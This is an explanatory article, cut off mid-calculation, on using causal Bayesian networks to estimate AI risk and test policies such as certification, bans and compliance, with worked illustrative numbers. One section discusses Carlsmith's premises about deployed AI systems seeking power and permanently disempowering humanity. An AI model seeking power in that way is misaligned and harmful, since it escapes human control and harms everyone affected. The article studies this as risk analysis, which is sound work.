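# Testing AI policies in Bayesian network risk models: interventions and "what if" questions

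## What is a Bayesian network model of AI risk?

A Bayesian network is a way of writing down an uncertain argument so that anyone can calculate what follows from it. It consists of variables, arrows that link them without forming a loop, and a table of probabilities for each variable. Bayesian networks are an old tool in fields such as medical diagnosis, where they link diseases to symptoms. More recently, researchers have begun to build them for risks from artificial intelligence (AI), partly to compare policies.

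A Bayesian network model of AI risk is meant to help answer questions such as how much the risk of serious harm would fall if a government required every developer to obtain a safety certificate before releasing a new AI system. The answer depends on how often developers build dangerous systems now, how many of those they release, how many the certifier would catch, and what companies would do to get round the rule. People disagree about all of these, and in ordinary prose it is hard to see which disagreements affect the answer.

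In the white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue for using Bayesian networks to assess cyber risk from AI. AI companies have published thresholds meant to mark when an AI model adds too much risk of cyberattack. They say many of these thresholds rest only on tests of what a model can do or on narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to actual harm. A network lets an analyst combine test results, reports of real attacks and expert judgement in one calculation, and update it when new evidence arrives. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the variables, the arrows and the numbers.

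### Variables, arrows and tables

A variable is anything that can turn out in more than one way, such as whether a company releases a system. An arrow from one variable to another makes the first a parent of the second. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. A yes-or-no variable with no parents needs only one probability.

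*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on turning written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks, introduces them with the textbook example of a lawn. Rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, and rain also affects whether the sprinkler runs. The grass therefore has two parents, and its table has four rows. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and the sprinkler runs, 0.80 with rain alone, 0.90 with the sprinkler alone, and 0.01 with neither.

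One formula ties the tables together:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of one complete description of how everything turned out, for example that it rained, the sprinkler stayed off and the grass got wet. We find it by looking up the probability of each variable's value in the row that matches its parents' values, then multiplying these probabilities together. Mathematicians call this the factorisation of the joint distribution. The probability of a single event, such as wet grass, is the sum of these products over every complete description in which the event happens.

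The formula is useful because the modeller can leave out arrows. The joint probabilities of any set of variables can be written as a product in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones, so a network with every possible arrow makes no assumptions and doesn't reduce the number of probabilities needed. Leaving out an arrow assumes that, once you know a variable's parents, knowing the other earlier variables wouldn't change its probabilities. Twenty yes-or-no variables can combine in 1,048,576 ways, which is too many to assign a probability to each. If no variable has more than three parents, the network needs at most 160 probabilities.

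### A real argument: Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument about AI risk with explicit probabilities is in Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or political strategy; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith worries that some of these systems will be misaligned, meaning that they seek power in ways nobody intended.

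Carlsmith broke the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

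| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
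| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's original answer was about 5%. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", with good reason, since his low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In a note of May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises, so it's unclear which of them he had come to find more likely. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's future, though that statement has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six-premise route.

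Splitting the argument up has an obvious benefit, which is that it shows where people part ways. The superforecasters gave a total of 1%, and one might guess that they were simply more sceptical throughout. They weren't. On the first three premises taken together they were twice as worried as Carlsmith (about 42% against 21%). The whole gap comes from the last three, where his figures multiply to about 25% and theirs to 0.5%. Someone who wanted to settle the dispute would do well to leave forecasts of AI progress alone and look at whether societies contain damage once it starts. (Part of the gap isn't even empirical: Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics.)

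### What a network adds to a chain

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* says that Carlsmith's reasoning maps naturally onto a network. (The premises and probabilities that the chapter lists differ from those in Carlsmith's report.) That's right, but his six numbers fill only a small part of the network's probability tables. If each premise is a yes-or-no variable with all the earlier ones as parents, the first table has one row, the second two, the third four, and so on up to thirty-two for the sixth, for a total of sixty-three. Carlsmith filled in only one row per table, the one where all the earlier premises are true.

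Many of the other rows don't matter, since nobody can deploy a system that is impossible to build, but some do. Carlsmith pointed out that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. Somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy them by accident. He therefore called the product a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for the missing routes. A network has rows for those routes, so the calculation includes them.

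A second gap, more directly relevant to policy, is that competition between developers has no premise of its own, even though it comes up throughout Carlsmith's reasons. It helps explain why companies might deploy systems they have doubts about (premise 3), why less careful companies would lead others to take similar risks (premise 4), and why cautious actors might struggle to correct the problem afterwards (premise 5). If you learned that competition was going to be fierce, you should raise several of the six probabilities together, but the chain has no place to enter that fact once and have it affect them all. In a network, competition can be a variable with arrows into each step it influences.

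The chain also makes all policies look alike, because halving any one of the six probabilities halves the total. This holds only if the policy leaves the other five unchanged. A certification rule surely wouldn't, because it would change what companies build as well as what they release.

People also find it hard to supply the numbers a chain needs. Carlsmith listed ways such estimates can go wrong. Forecasters may fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less closely connected than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities, so that adding premises lowers the overall probability. The superforecasters' figures may show errors like these. When Good Judgment asked them directly for the probability that all six premises hold, the median answer was 1%, but the product of their median answers to the six separate questions is about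 0.2%. I wouldn't put too much weight on that gap, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products, even if every member is consistent.

A network doesn't solve this problem, and it needs more numbers than a chain does. It is worth using only where the modeller can justify leaving arrows out.

### The example network

A model small enough to work through by hand shows all of this at once. The example network has four yes-or-no variables:

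- Pressure: the developer faces strong competition to release quickly.
- Unsafe: the system that it builds has a dangerous flaw.
- Deployed: the developer releases the system.
- Harm: serious harm follows.

Arrows run from Pressure to Unsafe and Deployed, from Unsafe to Deployed and Harm, and from Deployed to Harm. Every number below is invented for illustration.

| Variable | Parents' values | Probability of "yes" (illustration) |
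|---|---|---|
| Pressure | (no parents) | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | pressure | 0.3 |
| Unsafe | no pressure | 0.1 |
| Deployed | pressure, unsafe | 0.8 |
| Deployed | pressure, safe | 0.9 |
| Deployed | no pressure, unsafe | 0.3 |
| Deployed | no pressure, safe | 0.7 |
| Harm | unsafe, deployed | 0.2 |
| Harm | unsafe, not deployed | 0.02 |
| Harm | safe, deployed or not | 0 |

In these tables, pressure makes a flaw three times as likely and makes the developer less cautious about releasing a flawed system. Without pressure, a developer releases 30% of its unsafe systems and 70% of its safe ones. Under pressure, it releases 80% and 90%, so a flaw has little effect on the decision. An unsafe system that stays in the laboratory still carries a small risk, because a thief might copy it or the staff might use it. The tables assign safe systems zero risk, which is a simplification, because criminals can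 misuse a system that has no flaw.

The model has no arrow from Pressure to Harm, so competition affects harm only through what developers build and what they release. A reader who thinks competition also slows the response to an accident would add that arrow.

For these variables the factorisation reads:

P(Pressure, Unsafe, Deployed, Harm) = P(Pressure) × P(Unsafe | Pressure) × P(Deployed | Pressure, Unsafe) × P(Harm | Unsafe, Deployed)

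The baseline, meaning the risk before any policy, takes three steps. Start with the probability that the system is unsafe, which can come about with pressure or without it:

P(Unsafe) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22

Next, multiply each of those two parts by the matching probability of release:

P(Unsafe and Deployed) = 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.144 + 0.012 = 0.156

That leaves 0.22 − 0.156 = 0.064 for unsafe systems that the developer holds back. Safe systems do no harm here, so only two routes remain:

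P(Harm) = 0.156 × 0.2 + 0.064 × 0.02 = 0.0312 + 0.00128 = 0.03248

The illustrative baseline risk is therefore about 3.25%. Nearly all of it (3.12 percentage points) comes from unsafe systems that developers release, and most of that arises under pressure.

A chain in Carlsmith's style multiplies the probabilities that the system is unsafe, that the developer deploys it, and that harm follows. The developer deploys 0.156 ÷ 0.22, or about 71%, of unsafe systems, so the chain gives 0.22 × 0.71 × 0.2, or 3.12%. This leaves out the laboratory route, which is a small loss. The larger problem arises when conditions change, because the 71% is a weighted average of the 80% deployment rate under pressure and the 30% rate without it, and the chain doesn't include the two rates separately.

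Suppose that the probability of pressure were 0.3 instead of 0.6. P(Unsafe) would drop to 0.16. An analyst who put that into the chain and kept the 71% would get about 2.3% for the deployed route. The correct figure from the tables is 1.9%, because developers under less pressure also hold back more of the unsafe systems that they do build. The chain captures only one of the two effects. (These figures too are illustrations.)

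### Arrows that mean dependence and arrows that mean cause

So far, the arrows have only specified which inputs each table needs, which is enough to calculate a baseline. Whether an arrow also means that one thing causes another is a separate question, and it's easy to assume that it does without noticing.

*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) calls the slide from a probabilistic to a causal reading of the arrows "potentially dangerous" and shows why with three variables, A, B and C. The arrows can run A → B → C, A ← B ← C or A ← B → C. These graphs make very different causal claims, but they all imply that once you know B, learning A doesn't help you predict C. No amount of data on how A, B and C vary together could show which graph is right.

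Arrows in a Bayesian network don't automatically represent causes. *Causality* (2018) shows this with two different graphs that represent the same probabilities for education, ability and earnings. One graph has a path of arrows from education through ability to earnings, while the other has no path from education to earnings. If arrows automatically meant causes, education would both affect earnings and have no effect on them.

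The same thing can happen in the example network. The arrow between Pressure and Unsafe could be reversed, so that an unsafe system makes pressure more likely. One possible explanation is that developers that skimp on safety move faster, and so start the races they then find themselves in. In the reversed network, Unsafe has a probability of 0.22, and Pressure has a probability of about 0.82 when the system is unsafe and 0.54 when it is safe. With the other two tables unchanged, every combination of the four variables is exactly as likely as before, so the baseline is still 3.25%.

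Suppose a government removes competitive pressure altogether, which the literature writes with a "do" operator. If pressure causes unsafe systems, as in the original network, P(Unsafe) falls from 0.22 to 0.1. Developers release 30% of the unsafe systems, and the risk drops to 0.74%. If the arrow runs the other way, removing pressure doesn't change what developers build. P(Unsafe) stays at 0.22, the only gain comes from more cautious release, and the risk drops to 1.63%. Although the two illustrative networks agree on every observable frequency, their estimates of the remaining risk differ by more than a factor of two.

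A policy question therefore needs a network whose arrows stand for causes. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls such networks causal graphical models and treats an ordinary Bayesian network as a description of probabilities only. *Bayesian Causal Inference with Gaussian Process Networks* (2024) counts an arrow from one variable to another as causal if intervening to change the first, while holding all the other variables fixed, changes the probabilities of the second.

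The causal reading also assumes that the network includes every common cause of any two of its variables. In the example network, careless management might both produce flaws and lead to rushed deployment. If so, part of the link between Unsafe and Deployed would come from a variable missing from the network, and a rule that fixed the flaws without changing the management would not have the effect that the tables imply. The example network assumes that no such variable exists and that all five of its arrows are causes. For a real model of AI risk, someone has to argue for both assumptions from knowledge of how developers behave, because the probabilities alone can't establish them.

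## Why is adopting a policy different from observing one?

Once the arrows in a network stand for causes, an analyst can use it to ask two questions that sound almost the same: how likely is serious harm in a country that has a strict AI safety standard, and how likely would it be if a government imposed one?

The first question requires conditioning, which means entering the standard as an observation and updating every other probability accordingly. The second requires an intervention, which changes how the variable gets its value. The answers often differ because governments have reasons for adopting standards, and those reasons may be linked to harm independently of the standards themselves.

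### A warning sign that misleads

A network with three yes-or-no variables is enough to show the problem. This network is separate from the example network, and its numbers are also only illustrative.

- Warning: tests show that new AI systems have dangerous capabilities.
- Standard: the government adopts a strict safety standard.
- Harm: serious harm follows.

Arrows run from Warning to both Standard and Harm, and from Standard to Harm.

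| Illustration | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of countries | 30% | 70% |
| Probability that the government adopts the standard | 80% | 10% |
| Probability of harm under the standard | 10% | 1% |
| Probability of harm without the standard | 20% | 2% |

The standard halves the risk of harm whether or not there has been a warning. We can imagine 10,000 countries that behave exactly as the table describes, and an observer who sees only which of them have the standard and which suffer harm.

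Of the 3,000 countries with a warning, 2,400 adopt the standard, and 240 of those suffer harm. Of the 7,000 without a warning, 700 adopt it, and 7 of those suffer harm. That makes 247 cases among the 3,100 countries with the standard (8.0%). The other 6,900 countries have 120 cases after a warning and 126 without one, or 246 in total (3.6%). Harm is more than twice as common in countries with the standard. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

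The 8.0% correctly answers the first question. Someone who knows only that a country has the standard should raise the probability that it had a warning from 30% to 77%, and should be more worried as a result. But the difference between 8.0% and 3.6% is not the effect of the standard.

### Deleting one factor

To answer the second question, start from the factorisation:

P(Warning, Standard, Harm) = P(Warning) × P(Standard | Warning) × P(Harm | Warning, Standard)

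The middle factor describes how governments decide. If an outside rule imposes the standard everywhere, governments no longer decide, so that factor has to go. The other two stay, with Standard set to "yes":

P(Warning, Harm | do(Standard = yes)) = P(Warning) × P(Harm | Warning, Standard = yes)

The expression do(Standard = yes) denotes a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a single value and cuts the arrows into it. The general rule for finding the probabilities under do(X = x) is called "truncated factorisation". It removes the factor for X, keeps all the other factors with X set to x, and gives probability zero to any outcome in which X has another value.

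Here the rule gives:

P(Harm | do(Standard = yes)) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037

P(Harm | do(Standard = no)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074

So the illustrative risk is 3.7% if every country has the standard and 7.4% if none does. The observed comparison had the sign wrong.

Keeping the other factors unchanged assumes that forcing the standard on a country affects neither the test results nor how well the standard works there. A government that adopts a rule willingly may enforce it better than one that is forced to adopt it, and in that case P(Harm | Warning, Standard) would also need to change.

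It also matters what the policy is compared with. At present 31% of these countries have the standard already, and the overall risk is 4.93%. Imposing it on the rest would bring the risk down to 3.7%, a cut of about a quarter. The halving applies only against a world in which no country has the standard at all. (Many real policies don't fix a variable outright but shift its probabilities, which makes them soft interventions.)

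### When the two calculations agree

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer for a variable with no parents. The network contains no causes of such a variable, so observing its value gives no information about earlier variables, and an intervention has no incoming arrows to cut. Competitive pressure has no parents in the example network, so the illustrative risk of 0.74% without pressure applies both when developers are observed to face none and when an intervention removes it.

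If the arrow between Pressure and Unsafe were reversed, Unsafe would be a parent of Pressure. The 0.74% would then be only what an observer would find, and removing the pressure would have a smaller effect.

A variable's parents don't bias the observed comparison if they affect the outcome only through that variable. If Warning had no direct arrow into Harm, the comparison would correctly measure the effect of the standard.

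Where the parents do have another route to the outcome, an analyst who has data on them can compare like with like. Among countries with a warning, observed harm is 10% with the standard and 20% without it. Among countries without one, it is 1% and 2%. An intervention would produce the same rates within each group. Averaging over the countries that chose the standard gives the wrong overall rate because 77% of them had a warning, so the 10% figure gets too much weight. The interventional calculation weights the two groups by their share of all countries, 30% and 70%. This works because Warning is the only parent of Standard and the analyst has data on it. A randomised trial needs neither condition, because a coin flip decides who gets the standard, which removes any arrow into Standard in the real world.

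### What-if scenarios

Much practical advice on Bayesian networks doesn't distinguish adopting a policy from observing one. Jackson and colleagues list scenario analysis among the uses of a network for AI cyber risk, with policymakers exploring what-if questions "by entering theoretical states for each node" (a node is a variable). Most Bayesian network software treats an entered state as an observation and conditions on it.

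Suppose a ban on releasing new systems is modeled by entering Deployed = no in the example network as an observation. The illustrative risk falls from 3.25% to 0.60%, but the probability of competitive pressure also falls, from 60% to 36%, and the probability that the system is unsafe rises from 22% to 30%. These changes make sense as inferences about a developer that chose to hold a system back, but not as effects of a ban, which would come after the competitive pressure and apply to every developer whatever it had built. Under do(Deployed = no), pressure stays at 60%, unsafe systems stay at 22%, and the risk is 0.22 × 0.02, or 0.44%.

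The error is small here and doesn't change the conclusion about the ban, but in the warning-sign example the same procedure would make a good policy look harmful. An analyst can only tell which case applies by doing the interventional calculation, which makes the observational one unnecessary.

The advice is sound when the scenario is a development that comes about in the ordinary way, such as a surge in phishing, because the analyst should then update beliefs about its causes. It is also sound for what Jackson and colleagues call diagnostic reasoning, which works backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. Their sensitivity analysis varies only variables without parents, where the two calculations agree. But they also hope a network can show which defensive measure would reduce risk the most, and the advice is not sound for that question. To answer it, the analyst has to delete the arrows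 into the variable that represents the measure before entering its state.

### Forecasts of the form "risk if law X passes"

Forecasters often get questions such as "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2040 if Congress passes a licensing law by 2030?" Taken literally, this is a request to condition on the law passing. A good forecaster will think about the kind of world in which Congress passes such a law, and something may well have gone badly wrong in that world.

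If forecasters know the warning-sign tables perfectly, they will put the risk at 8.0% if the law passes and 3.6% if it doesn't, and both forecasts will be well calibrated. A legislator who treats the difference as the effect of the law will vote against it, even though it halves the risk. The forecasts would suit an insurer, who wants to estimate the risk after learning that the law has passed.

The bias can also make a law look more effective than it is. If laws pass mainly in countries with competent governments and cautious companies, a conditional forecast will include the effects of that competence and caution in the law's apparent effect. Because the bias can go in either direction, there is no standard correction for it.

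One remedy is to include the common causes in the question, asking for the risk with and without the law if there has been a warning, and again if there hasn't. That works only if the question covers everything that affects both legislators' decisions and harm, which for a real law might include accidents, elections and lobbying by the companies concerned. Another is to ask directly about an intervention, in which the law comes into force for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looks. That is the question the legislator cares about, but the answers are hard to score because a law may never pass for such reasons. Conditional forecasts are easier to score because anyone can check them against what happens after the law passes or fails.

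### How economists made the same mistake

Some economists ran into this problem when predicting the effects of policies from data, long before anyone built networks of AI risk. In *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, Balke and Pearl (2013) criticised what they described as the most popular methods behind economic policy. The paper dates from the mid-1990s and went online in 2013, so the criticism concerns mid-1990s practice. To predict the effect of a tax rate, an economist would look at past data and estimate the average outcome in periods when the rate was at that level. This method, called reduced-form analysis, uses conditioning to predict the effect of an intervention.

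The method is valid only if past governments set the tax rate without responding to anything else that affected the outcome, but they were constantly reacting to economic indicators and political pressure. Balke and Pearl thought economists had confused two properties of a policy variable. A government can set a tax rate from outside when it makes a new decision, but it doesn't follow that past tax rates were independent of the rest of the economy. Requiring that independence would rule out most variables that anyone wants to control, including interest rates and quotas.

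Their example is a price control on coffee. With the small random terms gathered into two catch-all quantities, which one might call taste and cost, the model is:

demand = −1.8 × price + taste

price = 0.5 × demand + cost

Taste averages 19 and cost averages 0, so the average price is $5 and average demand is 10 units. If the government fixes the price at $7, the second equation no longer applies, and the first gives an expected demand of 19 − 12.6, or 6.40 units. An economist who looked at occasions when the price happened to be $7 would expect 9.66 units.

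The gap comes from taste. Prices often reach $7 because households want more coffee than usual, and on those occasions taste averages about 22.3. A price control doesn't make anyone fonder of coffee. Reading the effect off the data would suggest that the control cuts demand by about a third of a unit, when it would really cut it by 3.6. (Price and demand depend on each other here, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow, but deleting the equation for the controlled variable works in the same way.)

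Balke and Pearl invented these numbers, so the example shows how large the error can get, not how large it was in any actual study. They also distinguished this error from a better-known objection by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when they learn of a policy. Conditioning gives the wrong answer even for a physical system whose parts cannot learn of a policy. A model of AI policy has to deal with both problems, and solving one does not help with the other.

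### Seeing, doing and imagining

In their 2025 technical report *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim sort questions into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. In their example, the seeing question is how body mass index (BMI) varies among people who choose a given diet. The doing question is what BMI people have when someone else assigns them that diet. The imagining question is what BMI people who would naturally eat one diet would have had on the other.

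Most policy questions are about doing, and these are called interventional queries in the rest of the framework. Imagining covers counterfactuals about past events, such as whether a rule would have prevented a particular accident.

The coffee example shows how the second and third levels differ. Its model has a third variable, the demand for tea, which averages 8 units and rises with the price of coffee. If the government fixes the coffee price at $7 and tea demand then turns out to be only 4 units, expected coffee demand is still 6.40, because with the coffee price fixed, tea demand is not evidence about the taste for coffee. But if tea demand is 4 units now, before any control, that suggests that coffee is currently cheap, and so that the taste for it is probably weaker than usual. Had the price been $7 in these circumstances, expected coffee demand would have been 5.13. Balke and Pearl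 point out that if tastes change slowly, 5.13 is also the better prediction for a control imposed today. The control would apply to the current market, and current tea demand is evidence about the state of that market.

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that answering a question at one level generally requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. Yang and Bareinboim connect the theorem to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes in, no causes out". An interventional query therefore requires a network with causal arrows.

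Yang and Bareinboim advise against building a model for the highest level and using it for everything, because the extra assumptions are harder to test. Random sampling can check claims about seeing, and randomised trials can check claims about doing, but some claims about imagining can't be checked by any experiment, even in principle. An analyst who only wants to know what effect a standard would have has no reason to make those extra assumptions.

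### Does causal reasoning need its own notation?

Researchers agree that seeing differs from doing, but they disagree about whether expressing the difference requires a special operator. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with the do-operator, has argued for decades that the language of statistics needs this addition. The statistician Andrew Gelman has found it "baffling" that Pearl and his colleagues wrap statistical problems in causal structure. After the two argued online in January 2019, Pearl (2019) wrote in *More on Gelman's views of causal inference* that Gelman's blog represents a huge number of practising statisticians, most of whom say little about causation.

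Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that ordinary probability is enough if the model covers every world the question is about. Their example is aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it, so higher doses can go with longer headaches even when the drug works. Their solution is to write one joint distribution for two sets of variables, one for the people in the survey and one for people whose dose someone else sets. In the second set, the dose no longer depends on how bad the headache is, but the body responds to aspirin as before. Conditioning on the survey data then gives the right answer about the second group, without a do-operator. On this view, do(X = x) is a convenient abbreviation for the second half of the model. *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019) reached the same conclusion earlier, and it also requires the model to include the worlds before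 and after the intervention.

The warning-sign example needs only one extra variable to work this way. The new variable, Mandate, has no parents and an arrow into Standard. When Mandate is "no", governments adopt the standard with the original probabilities of 80% and 10%. When it is "yes", every government has the standard. Conditioning on Mandate = yes gives an illustrative risk of 3.7%, the same as the do-operator. Entering theoretical states therefore also works, as long as the analyst enters them for a policy variable like this one. But Mandate has to be something the analyst sets, not an event that the network predicts. If it stood for a law that legislatures tend to pass after warnings, it would need an arrow from Warning, and conditioning on it would mislead in the same way as conditioning on Standard.

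The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't refute this. It shows that a Bayesian network of the observed world can't answer interventional queries, but a model of both worlds also specifies what happens under the policy, which is the kind of knowledge the theorem shows is needed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that the observed distribution alone is not enough, and Gelman agrees that data can't settle a causal question without substantive assumptions. They seem right to attribute the disagreement mainly to the word "statistical", which Pearl has used for the study of a fixed distribution and which many statisticians understand more broadly.

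The remaining choice is practical, and each approach guards against a different mistake. With the do-operator, an analyst can draw an arrow the wrong way round, fit the data perfectly, and never notice that the arrow's direction determined the answer. Writing out both worlds makes it harder to avoid asking whether removing competitive pressure would change what developers build, but the analyst still has to know the answer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call the problem a "complete non-issue" for someone who writes out both worlds.

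Someone who writes out the second world by hand can also change too much. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, discussing this risk, note that aspirin acts partly by lowering the body's prostaglandins. A modeller who makes everything except the headache independent of the dose will cut the main route by which the drug works. The truncated factorisation avoids this because it deletes the factor for the dose and leaves the body's response unchanged. An AI policy modeller would make the same mistake by modelling a rule that makes developers test for flaws, holding the number of flaws at its old level, and then reporting that testing does little good.

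## How is a safety standard written into the network?

Deleting a factor from the formula suits a policy that fixes the value of a variable, such as a ban on releasing new systems. Most safety standards do less than that. If developers must obtain a certificate before release, they still decide what to build and whether to apply, and the certifier will miss some flaws. An analyst representing such a rule has to decide which tables it changes, what the new probabilities are, and whether the network needs extra variables or arrows.

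### Hard and soft interventions

Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, use income and health to show the difference between a hard and a soft intervention. Researchers could in principle assign incomes by lottery. This would be a hard intervention because a person's income would no longer depend on education or on the parents' wealth. Adding a fixed amount, such as $10,000 a year, to each person's existing income would be a soft intervention. Educated people would still tend to earn more, so the arrows into income would stay in place, but their probabilities would change.

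Each kind changes only one factor in the formula. For a variable X and an intervention I that is either off or on, the factor for X is:

- with I off: P(X | parents of X)
- with a hard intervention on: P(X | I = on)
- with a soft intervention on: P(X | parents of X, I = on)

The lottery spreads people over many incomes, while do(X = x) gives everybody the same value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats a hard intervention as a soft one whose result is constant, which is convenient when thinking about tables. For example, a ban on release puts a zero in all four rows of the table for Deployed.

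The names in the literature are confusing. Eberhardt and Scheines call hard interventions "structural" and soft ones "parametric", and they mention that Korb (2004) calls them "independent" and "dependent". Their structural intervention only cuts the arrows into its target, whereas a structural change in the wider sense can also add arrows or variables. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) includes a soft intervention that gives its target an extra parent, so the line between changing a table and changing the graph isn't sharp.

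New arrows must not create a loop. For example, if a rule makes developers withdraw a system after an accident, an arrow from Harm to Deployed would create a loop, because Deployed is already a parent of Harm. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) makes the general point that a soft intervention can't make a variable depend on one of its own effects without producing a causal cycle. To represent the rule, the modeller has to divide time into periods, so that harm in one year affects release in the next.

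### Certification in the example network

Suppose a government requires a certificate before release, and the certifier stops 85% of the unsafe systems that developers would otherwise release. For now, assume that every developer complies and that the certifier passes every safe system. The requirement is a soft intervention on Deployed. It lowers the probability of releasing an unsafe system from 0.8 to 0.12 under pressure and from 0.3 to 0.045 without pressure.

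| Probability of release (illustration) | No policy | Certification | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, unsafe | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Pressure, safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No pressure, unsafe | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0 |
| No pressure, safe | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Resulting risk of serious harm | 3.25% | 0.86% | 0.44% |

The calculation follows the same steps as the baseline:

P(Unsafe and Deployed) = 0.18 × 0.12 + 0.04 × 0.045 = 0.0234

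P(Harm) = 0.0234 × 0.2 + (0.22 − 0.0234) × 0.02 = 0.00468 + 0.00393 = 0.0086

The illustrative risk falls by 73%, although the certifier stops 85% of unsafe releases. The gap comes from the systems that stay in the laboratory, which still carry a 2% risk each. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

P(Harm) = 0.0044 + 0.18 × P(Unsafe and Deployed)

The 0.0044 is the risk if developers release nothing, and 0.18 is the extra risk from releasing an unsafe system (0.2 instead of 0.02). Certification removes 85% of the second term but doesn't change the first, so a perfect certifier could only bring the risk down to 0.44%, the same as a ban. To reduce the risk further, a policy would have to reduce the number of unsafe systems or make them less dangerous inside the laboratory.

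The intervention for a safety standard should describe what the rule makes people do, and the analyst should then use the network to calculate how much safer systems become. Writing the standard as do(Unsafe = no) assumes that it fully achieves its purpose of making systems safe, which is what the analysis is meant to test. In the example network, this assumption gives a risk of zero.

The 85% is also easy to misread, because it applies only to unsafe systems that developers would have released. A certifier may do better than 85% on a test set of flawed systems, because the set may include obvious flaws that developers would have caught themselves before release. If the certifier tends to overlook the same flaws as the developers, it will stop a smaller share of the systems that reach it than of those in the test set.

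The analyst can also choose whether to store the new numbers or the rule that produced them. Suppose a reviewer persuades the analyst that developers under pressure release 60% of their unsafe systems, not 80%. The rule "stop 85%" now gives 0.09, but a stored value of 0.12 stays the same and understates the policy's effect. *Causal Abstraction* has a separate term, "interventional", for a replacement that, like this rule, depends on the mechanism it replaces. Most safety standards are probably easier to describe as rules, because people know more about how a certifier affects a developer's decisions than about the final release rate.

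### The policy as a variable

To compare several policies, an analyst can give each one a variable without parents, like Mandate in the warning-sign example. In the example network, Certification would be "off" or "on" and have one arrow into Deployed. The table for Deployed would then have eight rows, four from the original table and four from the certification column. *Hybrid Bayesian network discovery with latent variables by scoring multiple interventions* (2021) describes such variables as acting "like switching parents" because they select which set of probabilities applies.

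This keeps the old and new tables side by side so a critic can compare them, but the combined table is larger. With three separate switches pointing into Deployed, the four rows become thirty-two, and the analyst has to specify what happens under every combination of policies. The effects of the individual policies aren't enough to fill in these rows, because two tests that catch the same flaws may reduce risk little more than one does.

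A more detailed version adds a variable for the certificate, with Unsafe as a parent. Developers receive a certificate for 15% of unsafe systems and all safe ones. Release requires both a certificate and a developer that wants to release. Under pressure, a developer releases an unsafe system with probability 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12 as before, provided that the certifier's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's wishes. The extra variable doesn't change the results by itself, but it becomes useful when something else affects the certificate, for instance if developers in a hurry can choose a lenient certifier. The analyst can then draw an arrow from Pressure to the certificate and change the pass rates.

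### Developers who don't comply

So far we have assumed that every developer obeys the rule. We can relax this assumption by adding a variable called Compliance with an arrow into Deployed. When Compliance is "yes", the certification column of the table applies, and when it is "no", the original column does.

This has the same form as a model by Korb and colleagues that *The interventional Bayesian Gaussian equivalent score for Bayesian causal inference* (2022) describes. In that model a hard intervention succeeds with some probability, and otherwise the undisturbed network still holds. The arithmetic carries over to a soft intervention. If 70% of developers comply, whatever their circumstances, the illustrative risk is:

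0.7 × 0.86% + 0.3 × 3.25% = 1.58%

Compliance can matter more than how strict the rule is. A ban that 70% of developers obey gives 1.28%, which is worse than the 0.86% from certification that everyone obeys. The ban would need 85% compliance to do equally well. A government choosing between the two therefore needs to know how much more often developers would defy a ban than a certification requirement.

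The simple average works only if compliance is unrelated to the other variables. Suppose that 60% of developers comply under pressure and 85% without it. The overall rate is still 70%, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.70. But now there is an arrow from Pressure to Compliance, and each part of the calculation needs its own rate:

- Under pressure: 0.144 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.0706
- Without pressure: 0.012 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.85) = 0.0033

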